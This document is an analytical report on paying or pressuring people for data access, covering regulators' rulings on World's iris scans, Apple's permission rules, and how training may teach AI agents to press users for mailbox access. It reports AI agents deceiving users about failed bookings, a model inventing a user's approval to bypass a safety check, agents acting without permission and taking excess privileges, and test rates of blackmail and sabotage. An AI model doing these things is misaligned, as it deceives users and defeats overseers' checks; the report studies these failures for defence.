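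In the summer of 2023, thousands of people in Kenya queued for 25 tokens, then worth about 7,000 shillings, or roughly $50. The government suspended World's project within days. In a joint statement, the country's data protection and communications regulators objected that getting consent in return for money "borders on inducement". They also questioned how World stored the data and whether consumers were protected if the cryptocurrency failed.

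Kenya's High Court ruled in May 2025 on a case brought by the Katiba Institute, a constitutional rights group. It found that World had not adequately assessed the risks to people's data, a step Kenyan law requires, and that consent obtained through the tokens was not valid. The court ordered World to delete the Kenyan biometric data within seven days, under the data regulator's supervision. It also barred the project from collecting more without a proper assessment, or in exchange for cryptocurrency.

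In January 2025, within about ten weeks of World's launch in Brazil, the country's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, to stop giving cryptocurrency or any other compensation for iris scans. Participants had been getting tokens worth a few hundred reais, depending on the exchange rate. Brazilian law requires consent to the use of biometric data to be free, informed and specific. The ANPD reasoned that payment could interfere with a free decision, especially for poor people, to whom the money mattered more. It was also concerned that people could not have their data deleted or undo the collection by withdrawing consent. The ANPD's board rejected the company's appeal in February, then upheld the ban again in March and set a fine of 50,000 reais for each day of resumed payments.

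In October 2025, the National Privacy Commission of the Philippines announced a broader order, telling Tools for Humanity to stop all processing of Filipinos' personal data. People there had also received WLD tokens, whose value in pesos changed with the market. The commission found that the reward had undermined people's freedom to decide, and it faulted the company for giving unclear information and collecting more data than it needed.

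The three authorities agreed about consent but chose different remedies. Brazil's order barred the payment but let the company scan unpaid volunteers. This is a good test of whether people want a World ID for its own sake, but it doesn't help volunteers who don't understand the scan. The Kenyan and Philippine decisions also rested on failures that would have mattered even if World had paid nobody, so they don't show that a reward alone would have been enough to stop the project.

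None of the authorities ran anything like the pay-by-risk test, and they did not need it to decide whether a company had met its legal duty to obtain free consent. They inferred that it had not from people's poverty and the sensitivity of the data. The inference from poverty is open to the objection bioethicists make to caps on payment, that a ban takes $50 away from people who could have used it. The argument about withdrawal is stronger, because people can't change their irises, and a guarantee that they may withdraw consent means little if the company can't return what it took.

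World disputes much of this. It says that the Orb deletes the images after sending them to the user's phone, and that the tokens give people a share in the network rather than paying for their eye scans. The developer of an agent that rewards people for connecting a mailbox could make similar arguments. A mailbox isn't a biometric identifier, but it can contain medical letters and bank statements. In a country where a month of a useful agent costs several days' wages, a regulator that followed Brazil's reasoning could object to offering a free month in exchange for access.

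### Apple's rules for apps

Apple enforces its rules by rejecting apps, which is usually quicker than a lawsuit. The February 2026 edition of Apple's *App Review Guidelines* contains two rules about exchanging access for benefits. The broader one, 5.1.1(ii), prohibits any app that collects data about its users from making paid features depend on their agreeing to share that data.

The other rule, 5.1.2(i), covers what Apple calls system functionalities, such as notifications, location services and tracking. An app may not require people to turn these on to use the app, reach its content or functions, or receive "monetary or other compensation", which includes gift cards and codes. So a developer may not give users a $5 voucher for switching on tracking, even if the app works fully for people who refuse. European regulators would probably allow that voucher, and California law would require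 an estimate of what the tracking data is worth.

Other Apple rules come close to requiring least privilege. Apps should ask only for data relevant to their core function and, where possible, let users pick individual items instead of requesting all their photos or contacts. They must not "manipulate, trick, or force people" into agreeing to unnecessary access. For example, a social network must not make people turn on the microphone before they can post photos. Developers should also give users who refuse access an alternative, such as typing in an address by hand. They need explicit permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI.

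Apple does allow an app to use health data to give the user a benefit, such as a cheaper insurance premium, provided that the insurer submits the app and doesn't pass the data on. This is surprisingly lenient, given that health data is more sensitive than most and a lower premium for people who share it means a relatively higher one for people who don't.

Apple revised the guidelines on 16 October 2026. *Apple's rule 2.3.14 bans discount prices in App Store creative assets* (Rijo, 2026) lists Section 5, which contains the privacy rules, among the changes. Apple's post explaining that change was about nonconsensual intimate images and apps that deceive people about what the apps do. ConductAtlas' *Apps must respect user permission settings* records that the June edition already banned manipulating people into consent.

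In *App Rejected*, a developer describes adding a screen that explained why the app wanted the user's location, with "Continue" and "Not Now" buttons. Apple rejected the app and asked the developer to remove "Not Now", so that everyone who read the explanation went on to the system's own dialog. Although this removed one way to refuse, it made it easier to refuse for good and harder to put off the decision. An iPhone normally shows the location dialog once, and a user who refuses there has to change the setting by hand to allow access later. If users can tap "Not Now" first, the developer keeps its one chance to show the dialog and can ask again every week.

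### Full Disk Access on the Mac

Many Mac programs never go through App Review, because people can download them directly from the developer. Apple can still use macOS to limit what these programs can access. The most powerful macOS permission, Full Disk Access, gives an app access to files, mail, messages and browsing history all at once. Apple intended it mainly for backup software.

In early October 2026 Apple announced that it would require "very explicit user action" before an app could get Full Disk Access, because the risks would grow as AI agents became more capable. *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Apple gave no date or details. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) read the announcement as a response to Jason Aten's complaint that Muse had read his private messages. Heer found Aten's account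 confusing. Jeff Johnson, who tried to reproduce the events, concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. If so, the problem was more that Aten didn't know what he had allowed than that the agent broke in.

The details came in mid-November with a test version of macOS 27.3, and *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes the new procedure. When a user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the preselected button is "Choose Folders", which limits the app to what the user picks. To grant full access, the user must choose "Bypass System Protections", click a red button for each type of data, turn the access on and enter a password. A red stop sign then stays beside the app in the settings.

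Apple also split a permission that had let apps control other apps and read their data. Hackett (2026) explains in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* that a user can now give an automation tool access to Mail but not Messages. Users can make the app ask each time, and an indicator appears in the menu bar when one app controls another. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that early testers were already annoyed that they couldn't dismiss the indicator.

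Apple is using a default and obstacles to discourage people from granting access, the same techniques companies use on cookie banners to encourage it. Apple's use is easier to defend, because a user can grant more access later but can't take back what the agent has already read. But the obstacles don't help people work out which folders the agent needs. Tsai notes that an app can't pass that information to the system or find out which folders the user chose, so it has to explain the choice in its own window and send the user to the settings. For a travel agent, that leaves the developer in charge of the explanation, which is the most important part of the request. Tsai would also like a read-only option, which would suit an agent that only needs to look for receipts.

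The new procedure applies only to new requests. An agent that got Full Disk Access in September keeps it, so the people whose experience prompted the change may see no difference unless they check their settings. The procedure also doesn't limit what a developer can offer users in return for going through it.

Heer points out that Apple's AI features can use data from apps unless the user excludes them, while a rival has to ask for access. He doubts that Apple set the new limits to protect Siri, but he worries that large platform owners will use privacy as an argument against competitors, and he would prefer legislators to make such rules. His concern is reasonable, because if Apple's prompts are frightening enough, people may choose Siri regardless of which assistant is safer.

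### The travel agent under each set of rules

The table applies these rules to the invented travel agent. In this example, the developer is large enough for California's law to apply, is not a gatekeeper, and distributes the agent through Apple's store.

| Request | EU data protection law | California | Apple's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund search needs the mailbox | Lawful if no less intrusive method works | Lawful if proportionate to the task | Allowed, preferably with narrower access |
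| Free month for connecting the mailbox | Probably lawful if the ordinary service stays the same | Lawful with notice, opt-in and an estimate of value | Unclear |
| Booking stops until the user connects | Consent presumed invalid | Only if the difference matches the value of the data | Forbidden |
| Standing payment permission as a fare expires | Mostly outside its scope | Mostly outside its scope | No specific rule |
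| Same request in every session | Doubtful if it wears people down | No fixed limit without a reward | No clear limit in conversation |

A mailbox that an agent searches for refunds is likely to contain details of the user's health, and European law usually requires explicit consent to use them. It also contains other people's messages. The GDPR protects those people too, so the developer needs a legal ground for using their data that doesn't depend on the user's permission or on any incentive paid to the user.

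Whether Apple's guidelines allow the free month depends on how one reads them. Connecting a Gmail account isn't one of the system functionalities that 5.1.2(i) lists, so the ban on compensation may not apply. The rule about paid functions might apply, because the month gives people paid features in return for data. The developer could answer that anyone can buy the same features, so they don't depend on the data. In Europe, the open question is what happens when a user disconnects. Ending the free month early may be acceptable, but billing the user for the weeks already used would look like detriment.

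If an agent stops booking for users who refuse to connect a mailbox, European law protects them more than most theories of coercion do. It presumes that consent wasn't free if the developer made it compulsory. The developer has to overcome that presumption, so the user doesn't have to prove that they had no reasonable alternative. California law is more permissive. It bans retaliation against people who use their legal rights, such as opting out of the sale of their data, but refusing to connect a mailbox isn't clearly one of those rights. The developer might defend the loss of booking as a difference in service that reflects the value of the data. Neither legal system stops the developer from removing booking for everyone.

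The largest gap in these rules concerns the expiring fare, where the agent asks for standing permission to pay. Privacy laws regulate what companies do with data, not authority to spend money. European consumer law bans false claims that an offer is about to expire, but this deadline is real. European payment law lets people authorise a series of payments in advance and withdraw that authority later, but it has no rule against an agent waiting until the last four minutes to ask. Apple's code of conduct forbids tricking people into unwanted purchases. That might cover a later ticket that the user didn't want, but it doesn't obviously cover the earlier request for permission.

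The limits on repeated requests come closest to a simple rule. Under the Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper can repeat a request for consent that the user has refused only once a year, and California imposes a similar wait after someone turns down a financial incentive. Neither rule covers the travel agent, because its developer isn't a gatekeeper and it offers nothing in return for access to the mailbox. If it offered a free month, it would have to wait a year after a refusal, but without an offer it can ask again the next morning. Even where a waiting period applies, it is easier to enforce against a pop-up than against an agent that remarks, while looking up a flight, that it could have found a better one with access to the user's mail.

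## Why might training teach an agent to press for access, and how can that be prevented?

An agent may press for access to a user's mailbox every morning even if its developer never told it to. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the model behave more as it did in the high-scoring attempts. If access helps the agent finish tasks and pressing gets it more access, this process can teach it to press.

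### How a success score rewards pressing

Suppose the travel agent's developer counts a booking as a success if the user keeps it. Let s0 be the success rate without access to the mailbox, s1 the rate with access, and p the probability that a user grants it. Then

expected success = s0 + p × (s1 − s0)

Suppose the agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time without access to the user's mailbox (s0) and 80 per cent of the time with it (s1), because old confirmations show which hotels the user likes. If 30 per cent of users grant access, the agent succeeds 66 per cent of the time overall. If 70 per cent do, it succeeds 74 per cent of the time, although it is no better at booking trips. To gain those eight points by skill alone, it would have to raise its success rate without the mailbox from 60 to about 71 per cent, which is probably much harder than rewording its request for access.

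The formula doesn't account for why p went up. A clearer explanation raises p, but so does offering a free month, waiting until the fare is about to expire, or not mentioning that two forwarded receipts would be enough. Training on this score strengthens whichever of these raises p the most.

The habit also has to occur before training can strengthen it. In a simple model of selection, if the agent presses for access in a fraction q of its attempts and pressing adds 0.08 to the average score, q grows at a rate proportional to q(1 − q) × 0.08. It grows about 25 times as fast when the agent presses in half of its attempts as when it presses in 1 per cent. The habit could therefore stay rare through much of a training run and then spread quickly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common,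 since the debate about this still relies mostly on qualitative arguments. Nobody appears to have measured this for permission requests.

The argument depends on two further conditions. Some users in training, real or simulated, must be able to refuse, because an agent that starts every practice task with full access has nobody to persuade. The score must also leave out what the user loses by granting access. Suppose a good booking is worth $50 to a woman who values keeping her mail private at $15. Access adds $10 to what she can expect from the agent (20 per cent of $50), so she is right to refuse. If the agent persuades her to grant it, she can expect to be $5 worse off, but the agent's score goes up.

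### Training on what users like

Many developers also score models on whether users approve of their replies or keep using the product. Rewarding approval gives an agent another reason to press for access, because people tend to be pleased when it finishes a task and rarely know yet what harm the access will do them. Rewarding continued use has the same effect, since an agent connected to a user's mailbox can find more reasons to start a conversation.

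Scoring an agent on approval can also restrain it, because pushy requests annoy people. But this would probably remove the clumsy kinds of pressure and leave the smooth ones. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, for example, clinging replies put people off an app but the curiosity hook did not.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how badly training on approval can go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. They trained it on the conversations with the best and worst ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

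In one set of tasks, users asked an assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings if the assistant admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant was telling users that their bookings had gone through, or trying to talk them out of the trip. In another set, users talked to a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Even when only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

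The second result is more worrying for permissions, because an agent could learn to press only the people likely to give in, and the developer would see few complaints. But Williams and colleagues simulated all the users and picked situations in which bad behaviour would be rewarded, and none of the tasks involved a request for access. They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest about three times the size of Llama-3-8B. All of these models are now old and weak. A stronger one might be better at recognising that manipulation is wrong, or it might manipulate more effectively.

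Developers have since run into milder versions of the problem with real users. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give a reply a "Love Reaction". Its predictions for ten past updates had a correlation of 0.95 with the real reaction rates, but the reward model used alone would mainly have favoured a positive tone.

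*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving chatbots already in public use, concludes that models of user signals are unsuitable for direct optimisation. One reason is that users often rate the final answer but not an early clarifying question, so a model that predicts thumbs-up ratings gives a long reply a higher score than a clarifying question. A permission request resembles a clarifying question, so an agent trained on thumbs-up ratings might learn to avoid asking for permission even when it should.

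### Changing what the score counts

A developer could remove the gain from pressing by comparing each result with the one expected at that level of access. The agent would get credit only for beating 80 per cent if the user grants access to the mailbox, or 60 per cent if the user refuses. An agent of ordinary skill would then score zero on average in both cases, so raising p wouldn't increase its score.

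This only works if the developer estimates both rates accurately. If it puts s1 at 75 per cent when the true rate is 80, every grant is worth an extra five points and some of the incentive to press for access returns. Even with perfect estimates, an agent gains nothing by asking for access that would help. If asking takes time or loses it a few thumbs-up ratings, it will learn not to ask and will do a worse job, in which case Bob Lindsey would not have got his $54 for the shirts.

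Developers can also ask for the user's judgement after the task. The developer shows the user what the agent read, what it did with it and what else would have worked, then asks whether they would grant the access again. In the invented example below, each grant the user endorses adds the usual 0.2 to the agent's reward, and each one they regret subtracts 0.2. A neutral request states the purpose, scope and risk of the access and what happens if the user refuses, without offering a reward or applying pressure.

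| How the agent asks 100 users | Grants | Grants later endorsed | Score for success alone | Average score relative to access level | Score with later endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief request with no explanation | 30 | 27 | 66 | 0 | 64.8 |
| Neutral request | 40 | 37 | 68 | 0 | 66.8 |
| Pressing request | 70 | 38 | 74 | 0 | 61.2 |

Scoring for success favours the pressing request, scoring relative to access rates all three requests equally, and scoring with later endorsement favours the neutral request. That last result depends on penalising grants that users regret. If those grants earned zero instead, the pressing request would score 67.6 and the neutral one 67.4, because pressing gains one more grant that the user is later glad to have made.

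*RLHS* (2025) develops a similar idea for chatbots that advise shoppers. If people rate the advice on the spot, the chatbot can score well by making them too optimistic about the product. In *RLHS*, the advice is rated only after a model simulates what happens after the purchase, such as whether the product meets the buyer's needs, so the developer doesn't have to wait for real outcomes. A product's features are fairly easy to simulate, though, and a simulation that left out the delayed harms of connecting a mailbox would teach the agent that access is safe.

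Later endorsement has other weaknesses. Reviewing a grant takes the user's time, and users who have just got a good hotel may approve of almost anything that led to it. The agent also must not write the summary that users review, because it would have a reason to make the access look harmless. And a user can endorse a grant that exposes a brother's letters without knowing what the brother thinks.

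Developers could add evidence from what people do later. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviours over different periods instead of a single positive reaction, so that a developer can see which behaviour raises the score and count it as a negative. If an agent asks for access to a mailbox, one such behaviour could be the user disconnecting the mailbox from the agent within a month.

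### Written principles and how far they carry

Developers also write guidelines for how a model should behave and train it on them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should not exploit people's psychological weaknesses and should appeal to their self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. By that standard, a travel agent could mention a real saving but not invent urgency. The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models from pursuing data, credentials or other resources as ends in themselves, or adopting the goal of increasing OpenAI's sales. The rule about resources fits the travel agent less well, because an agent that presses for mailbox access to book a better trip is treating that access as a means.

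A model trained on such principles may not follow them in situations the training didn't cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this with tests in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also had the assistant explain its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

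The same improvement came from a very different set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. This set took about 3 million tokens, one twenty-eighth as many as the larger set of test-like examples. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Claude didn't first rewrite the answers to fit the constitution, the rate was 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

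Training directly on test-like cases produced good test results but didn't improve behaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original problem to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools and taught good behaviour that didn't carry over to agents. Adding descriptions of tools to those chats helped, even though the tools were useless for the tasks.

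None of these experiments involved a permission request, but they suggest that a developer could try training the agent to advise people on whether to give another company's agent access to their mailbox, and to explain its reasons. An agent that can explain why full access is excessive for finding two receipts may be less likely to request such access itself. The developer should also run this training with the mailbox tool present, or the agent may not apply what it learned in chat to real tasks.

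Researchers disagree about how much alignment training can help. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. A developer who reads an agent's written reasoning may therefore not find out why it waited until the last few minutes to ask for access.

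Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, got better results when they had AI agents devise training against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. OpenAI reported this year that rewarding traits such as truthfulness produced broad improvements. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced this result on one open model but got much weaker results on others, perhaps because their training data wasn't good enough.

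These findings are compatible if successful training depends on a good measure of the failure and good examples. Chen and colleagues picked failures that public benchmarks already measure. Pressure on consent is harder to measure, since a sentence about saving money can be honest advice in one conversation and manipulation in another. Written principles are worth training on, but a developer shouldn't rely on them alone to protect a user's mailbox from an agent.

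### Limits outside the model

The platform that runs the agent can limit some of the ways the agent persuades users. If the platform writes the request, the agent can't exaggerate the benefits in the prompt, although it can still do so in the conversation beforehand. Making permissions expire also reduces what the agent gains from each approval. In the booking model, permission for one trip is worth 0.2 of a success, while permission for the next 50 trips is worth ten successes. But expiring permissions require more prompts, and Michael and Roesner note that this can lead people to grant too much.

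*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) combines these ideas with least privilege. The system sits between the agent and services such as Gmail. The agent submits a plan, and the system works out the smallest set of permissions the plan needs. It then asks the user for any that are missing, using wording from the service's own documentation. By default, new permissions last until the session ends. Because the request follows the plan, it usually comes before the agent starts work, which would make it harder to surprise someone with a request just as a fare expires. However, an agent can still revise its plan halfway through and trigger another request.

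Services group the actions an app can take into permissions called scopes, and several scopes may allow the same action. Suppose the travel agent wants to search a mailbox, open the airline's messages and save a draft refund claim. An invented mail service offers these scopes:

| Scope | Actions it allows | Needed actions it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 3, including setting up mail filters | Search |
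| Read | 8 | Search, open |
| Draft | 4 | Save a draft |
| Full mailbox | 40 | All three |

A simple rule would pick the narrowest scope for each action: Search, Read and Draft. But Read already covers searching, so the Search scope would only add the power to set up filters, which could hide messages from the user. MiniScope instead looks at the whole plan at once. Give each scope a variable x that is 1 if the agent gets it and 0 if not, and minimise

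3x(Search) + 8x(Read) + 4x(Draft) + 40x(Full)

subject to one condition for each action:

- Searching: x(Search) + x(Read) + x(Full) ≥ 1
- Opening a message: x(Read) + x(Full) ≥ 1
- Saving a draft: x(Draft) + x(Full) ≥ 1

The solver chooses Read and Draft, which have a lower objective value (12) than the simple rule's choice (15) or the full mailbox (40). If the user has already granted Read, the solver fixes x(Read) at 1 and the agent asks only for Draft.

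Overlaps like this are common. In Google Calendar, an app can get permission for 24 of the 37 possible actions through more than one route. When Zhu and colleagues checked the connections that ChatGPT and Claude offered in 2025, they found six that requested more access than their features needed. ChatGPT's Calendar connection allowed 12 actions but needed only 5, and its Gmail connection allowed 50 but needed only 32. The Gmail connection requested permission to change and delete emails, although the app advertised only reading them. The extra permissions may have been included carelessly, but users who wanted the feature had to accept them.

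Agents also tend to take more access than they need when they choose their own tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 per cent of the time. It argues that this happens partly because systems check privileges only when the agent acts, so the agent has no reason to consider them while planning.

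MiniScope only partly solves this problem because it accepts the agent's plan. If the agent plans to search the entire mailbox when the user could have forwarded two receipts, the solver finds the smallest set of permissions that allows that search. An agent rewarded in training for gaining access could learn to write plans that need a lot of it. To prevent this, the platform would have to compare plans for the same task, which is a much harder problem.

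The measure that MiniScope minimizes is also crude. It counts actions, so permission to delete a message adds no more to the total than permission to list one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope doesn't discuss whether its answer is unique. If two sets of permissions tie, the solver may return one that exposes the user's contacts when the user would much rather have shared a calendar.

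Scopes are also broader than most tasks require, since "Read" access to email covers a doctor's letters as well as an airline's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege has to apply at several levels, including the details of each action and the data returned. For an airline refund, the platform might allow searches only for messages from airlines and return only the date, the amount and the booking number. The paper also recommends that developers measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users, as well as the attacks a system stops. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation of three months of Gmail use, people had to confirm between 18 and 60 per cent of requests, depending on how cautious they were. A predictor like the one Wu and colleagues built could answer some of those prompts.

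### When punishing requests backfires

The most obvious way to stop an agent nagging is to deduct points for each request, but this may teach it to use access without asking. Suppose the developer deducts 0.1 per request. If 30 per cent of users agree, asking now scores an average of 0.66 − 0.1 = 0.56, while booking without the mailbox scores 0.60, so the agent learns not to ask. But if the user once connected the mailbox for some other purpose, the agent may be able to read it for this task without asking. That scores 0.80, less whatever the developer deducts if the developer finds out.

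Suppose monitoring catches one in twenty cases of unauthorised access. Without a penalty for requests, the gap between 0.80 and 0.66 is 0.14, so the developer has to deduct more than 0.14 / 0.05 = 2.8 points per detected case to make asking the better choice. With the penalty, the best honest option is worth only 0.60, so the gap grows to 0.20 and the deduction has to exceed 4 points. Punishing requests therefore increases the advantage of unauthorised access unless the developer also punishes that access more heavily or catches it more often.

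No published experiment seems to have tested this with permission requests. The nearest evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of their booking assistant's training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The filter had removed the behaviour it could detect, and the assistant learned a subtler way to avoid a bad rating. Agents already sometimes act without asking, as Claude's chatbot did with the email draft and Codex did after a programmer's refusals.

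A developer can reduce the risk by penalising only pressure, such as repeating a request the user has refused or hiding a narrower option, and not neutral requests. It also helps to make unauthorised access impossible instead of only penalising it. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and checks every action against the permissions granted, so an agent without the Read scope can't open a message, however much it would gain by doing so. Once the user has granted Read, though, the system can't distinguish a search for hotel receipts from a search for bank statements, so the user again has to rely on the agent's training.

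## How can an agent be tested for pressure on consent?

No published test appears to measure whether agents offer rewards for permissions, or how such offers affect users' decisions. Existing tests cover related problems, such as how often chatbots use manipulative wording, whether people give in to it, and whether agents take more access than a task needs. Most of a test for pressure on consent could be built by combining them.

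### Scoring what chatbots write

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour. These include brand bias (favouring the developer's own products), user retention (trying to befriend the user) and sneaking (changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it). Three language models judged every reply. On average, they found the targeted behaviour in 48 per cent of conversations, ranging from 13 per cent for sycophancy to 79 per cent for sneaking.

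The prompts were meant to provoke bad behaviour, so 48 per cent is not an estimate of how often it occurs in ordinary use. The scores are also a poor guide to current agents, because the models all date from 2024 or earlier. The method has held up better than the scores, but one of its problems is that the Gemini judge was more lenient about brand bias in Gemini models than the other two judges were. That is a good reason not to let a developer's model be the only judge of its own requests.

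Kran and colleagues chose the categories in *DarkBench* mainly by considering what a company that sells chatbot subscriptions would gain from. They mention that models in other products might nag people or shame them for refusing, but *DarkBench* doesn't test for either behaviour, and both are among the most important to test for when an agent asks for permissions.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models support people's control over their own lives. The study tested 25 models, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, on six behaviours, using 500 simulated messages for each. Every reply starts with ten points, and a judge model deducts points for listed faults. For example, a model loses four points if it asks a clarifying question but misses the most important unknown. Average scores were low, from 24 per cent for asking clarifying questions to 42 per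 cent for avoiding value manipulation.

Of the six behaviours tested, avoiding value manipulation is the closest to respecting a refusal. The simulated user has an odd preference, such as a love of palindromes, and must choose between satisfying it and getting something conventional, such as money. A model scores well if it accepts the preference and badly if it steers the user towards the conventional option. Anthropic's models did best across all six behaviours but worst on this one, with 25 per cent. An adapted test could have a user say they would rather pay full fare than connect a mailbox, then check whether the agent accepts this or starts listing savings.

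The judge's scores agreed better with the average human rating (0.58) than individual people did with one another (0.32), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This is reassuring about the judge, but people evidently disagree about what supports someone's agency. Scores also changed sharply between generations of the same model. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent on keeping social boundaries with users, while Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent. A developer would therefore have to repeat a permission test for every new model.

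Both benchmarks score the model's reply to a single message, and no real person takes part. They therefore can't detect an agent that asks again the next morning, or show whether anyone would have said yes.

### Measuring what people do

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether manipulation works in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026). Participants formed an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which was told to use manipulative tactics in pursuit of a hidden goal. Others talked to the same model with the hidden goal but no such tactics, and with instructions not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards. Afterwards, participants could back their opinion by giving up part of a cash bonus,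 so the researchers could observe behaviour as well as beliefs.

In the policy conversations, a judge model looked for eight manipulative tactics, including false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when the tested model was told to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent when it was given only the goal. Yet the two versions often changed people's beliefs and behaviour by similar amounts. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, perhaps because people noticed them. These are correlations, so the tactics may not have caused the difference, but they do show that a developer can't work out how many users give in by counting pushy phrases. A polite agent could still get people to grant access they would otherwise refuse.

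People's own reports are also a poor guide. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics at set points. Eighty per cent never flagged a manipulative message. People who had no help followed 71.7 per cent of the recommendations that contained these tactics. Warnings at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7 per cent, but did not significantly improve people's flagging or their awareness of the manipulation afterwards.

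The study had no group with an honest chatbot, so nobody knows how much of the 71.7 per cent was due to manipulation and how much to recommendations people would have followed anyway. A test of permission requests should therefore include a neutral request for comparison.

### Tests of excessive access

Security researchers have been studying a different question, whether agents take more access than they need. In the 544 scenarios from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), agents could choose from three tools with low privileges and three with high ones, and they often picked an unnecessarily powerful tool. Human reviewers removed any scenario in which the weaker tools couldn't finish the job. Without that step, a test might count access an agent needed as excessive.

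*FORTIS* (2026) tests similar choices without telling the model to use the least privilege or labelling which options are more powerful, so any restraint has to come from the model. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) examines phone agents that answer permission pop-ups themselves, and notes that earlier tests checked only whether the agent got past the pop-up. *Ajar* (2026) keeps the model the same and scores how much unneeded privilege the surrounding defences leave open. There is no standard way to compare such results, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field lacks agreed criteria for judging least privilege.

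In all of these tests the agent chooses the access or a defence limits it, so no user has to be persuaded. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing persuasion. It puts the agent between a scripted user and a scripted platform, changes one feature of the user or platform at a time, and counts the agent's questions about consent and approval. The count measures how much of the user's attention the agent needs, but not whether a question came with an incentive, such as a free month, or how a real person would have answered.

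### What developers publish

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities, risks and test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, includes a test of large-scale manipulation. A version with reduced safety training had to run a political influence campaign on simulated social media. It scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the campaign's targets were other copies of Claude.

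Google DeepMind (2026) also focuses on severe harm, describing an exploratory threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour. An agent that talks users into connecting their mailboxes would fall far below such thresholds, even if it did so millions of times.

Anthropic also runs a broader audit, in which one model runs the tested model through about 4,100 simulated investigations and another scores the results on several dozen traits. Some of these traits relate to consent, including deceiving users, leaving out important facts, supporting users' autonomy and acting without a required approval. None of the traits that Anthropic describes under honesty, character or misaligned behaviour covers rewards offered for permissions. An agent that offered a free month and failed to mention a narrower option might score lower for the omission,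 but nobody could identify that from the average score.

While monitoring real work inside the company, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 had bypassed a safety check by inventing a quotation from the user. The check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion. Anthropic found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored. A test that counted only requests for permission would have missed the invented approval, because the agent never asked for a real one. Any test of pressure on consent should therefore also record access that the agent takes without permission.

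OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests in realistic browsing and office settings, the model was much less likely than its predecessor to make unauthorised transactions, gain excessive access or get around controls. These results are encouraging about what the agent does by itself, but they do not show how it behaves when its access depends on a user's answer.

### Six measures

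A test for pressure on consent has to measure both what the agent does and how it affects people. Four measures of the agent's conduct don't require human participants, because scripted users can grant or refuse access. The AI travel agent's request for mailbox access can illustrate all four.

The simplest is the share of requested permissions that the task uses:

share used = requested permissions the task uses / all requested permissions

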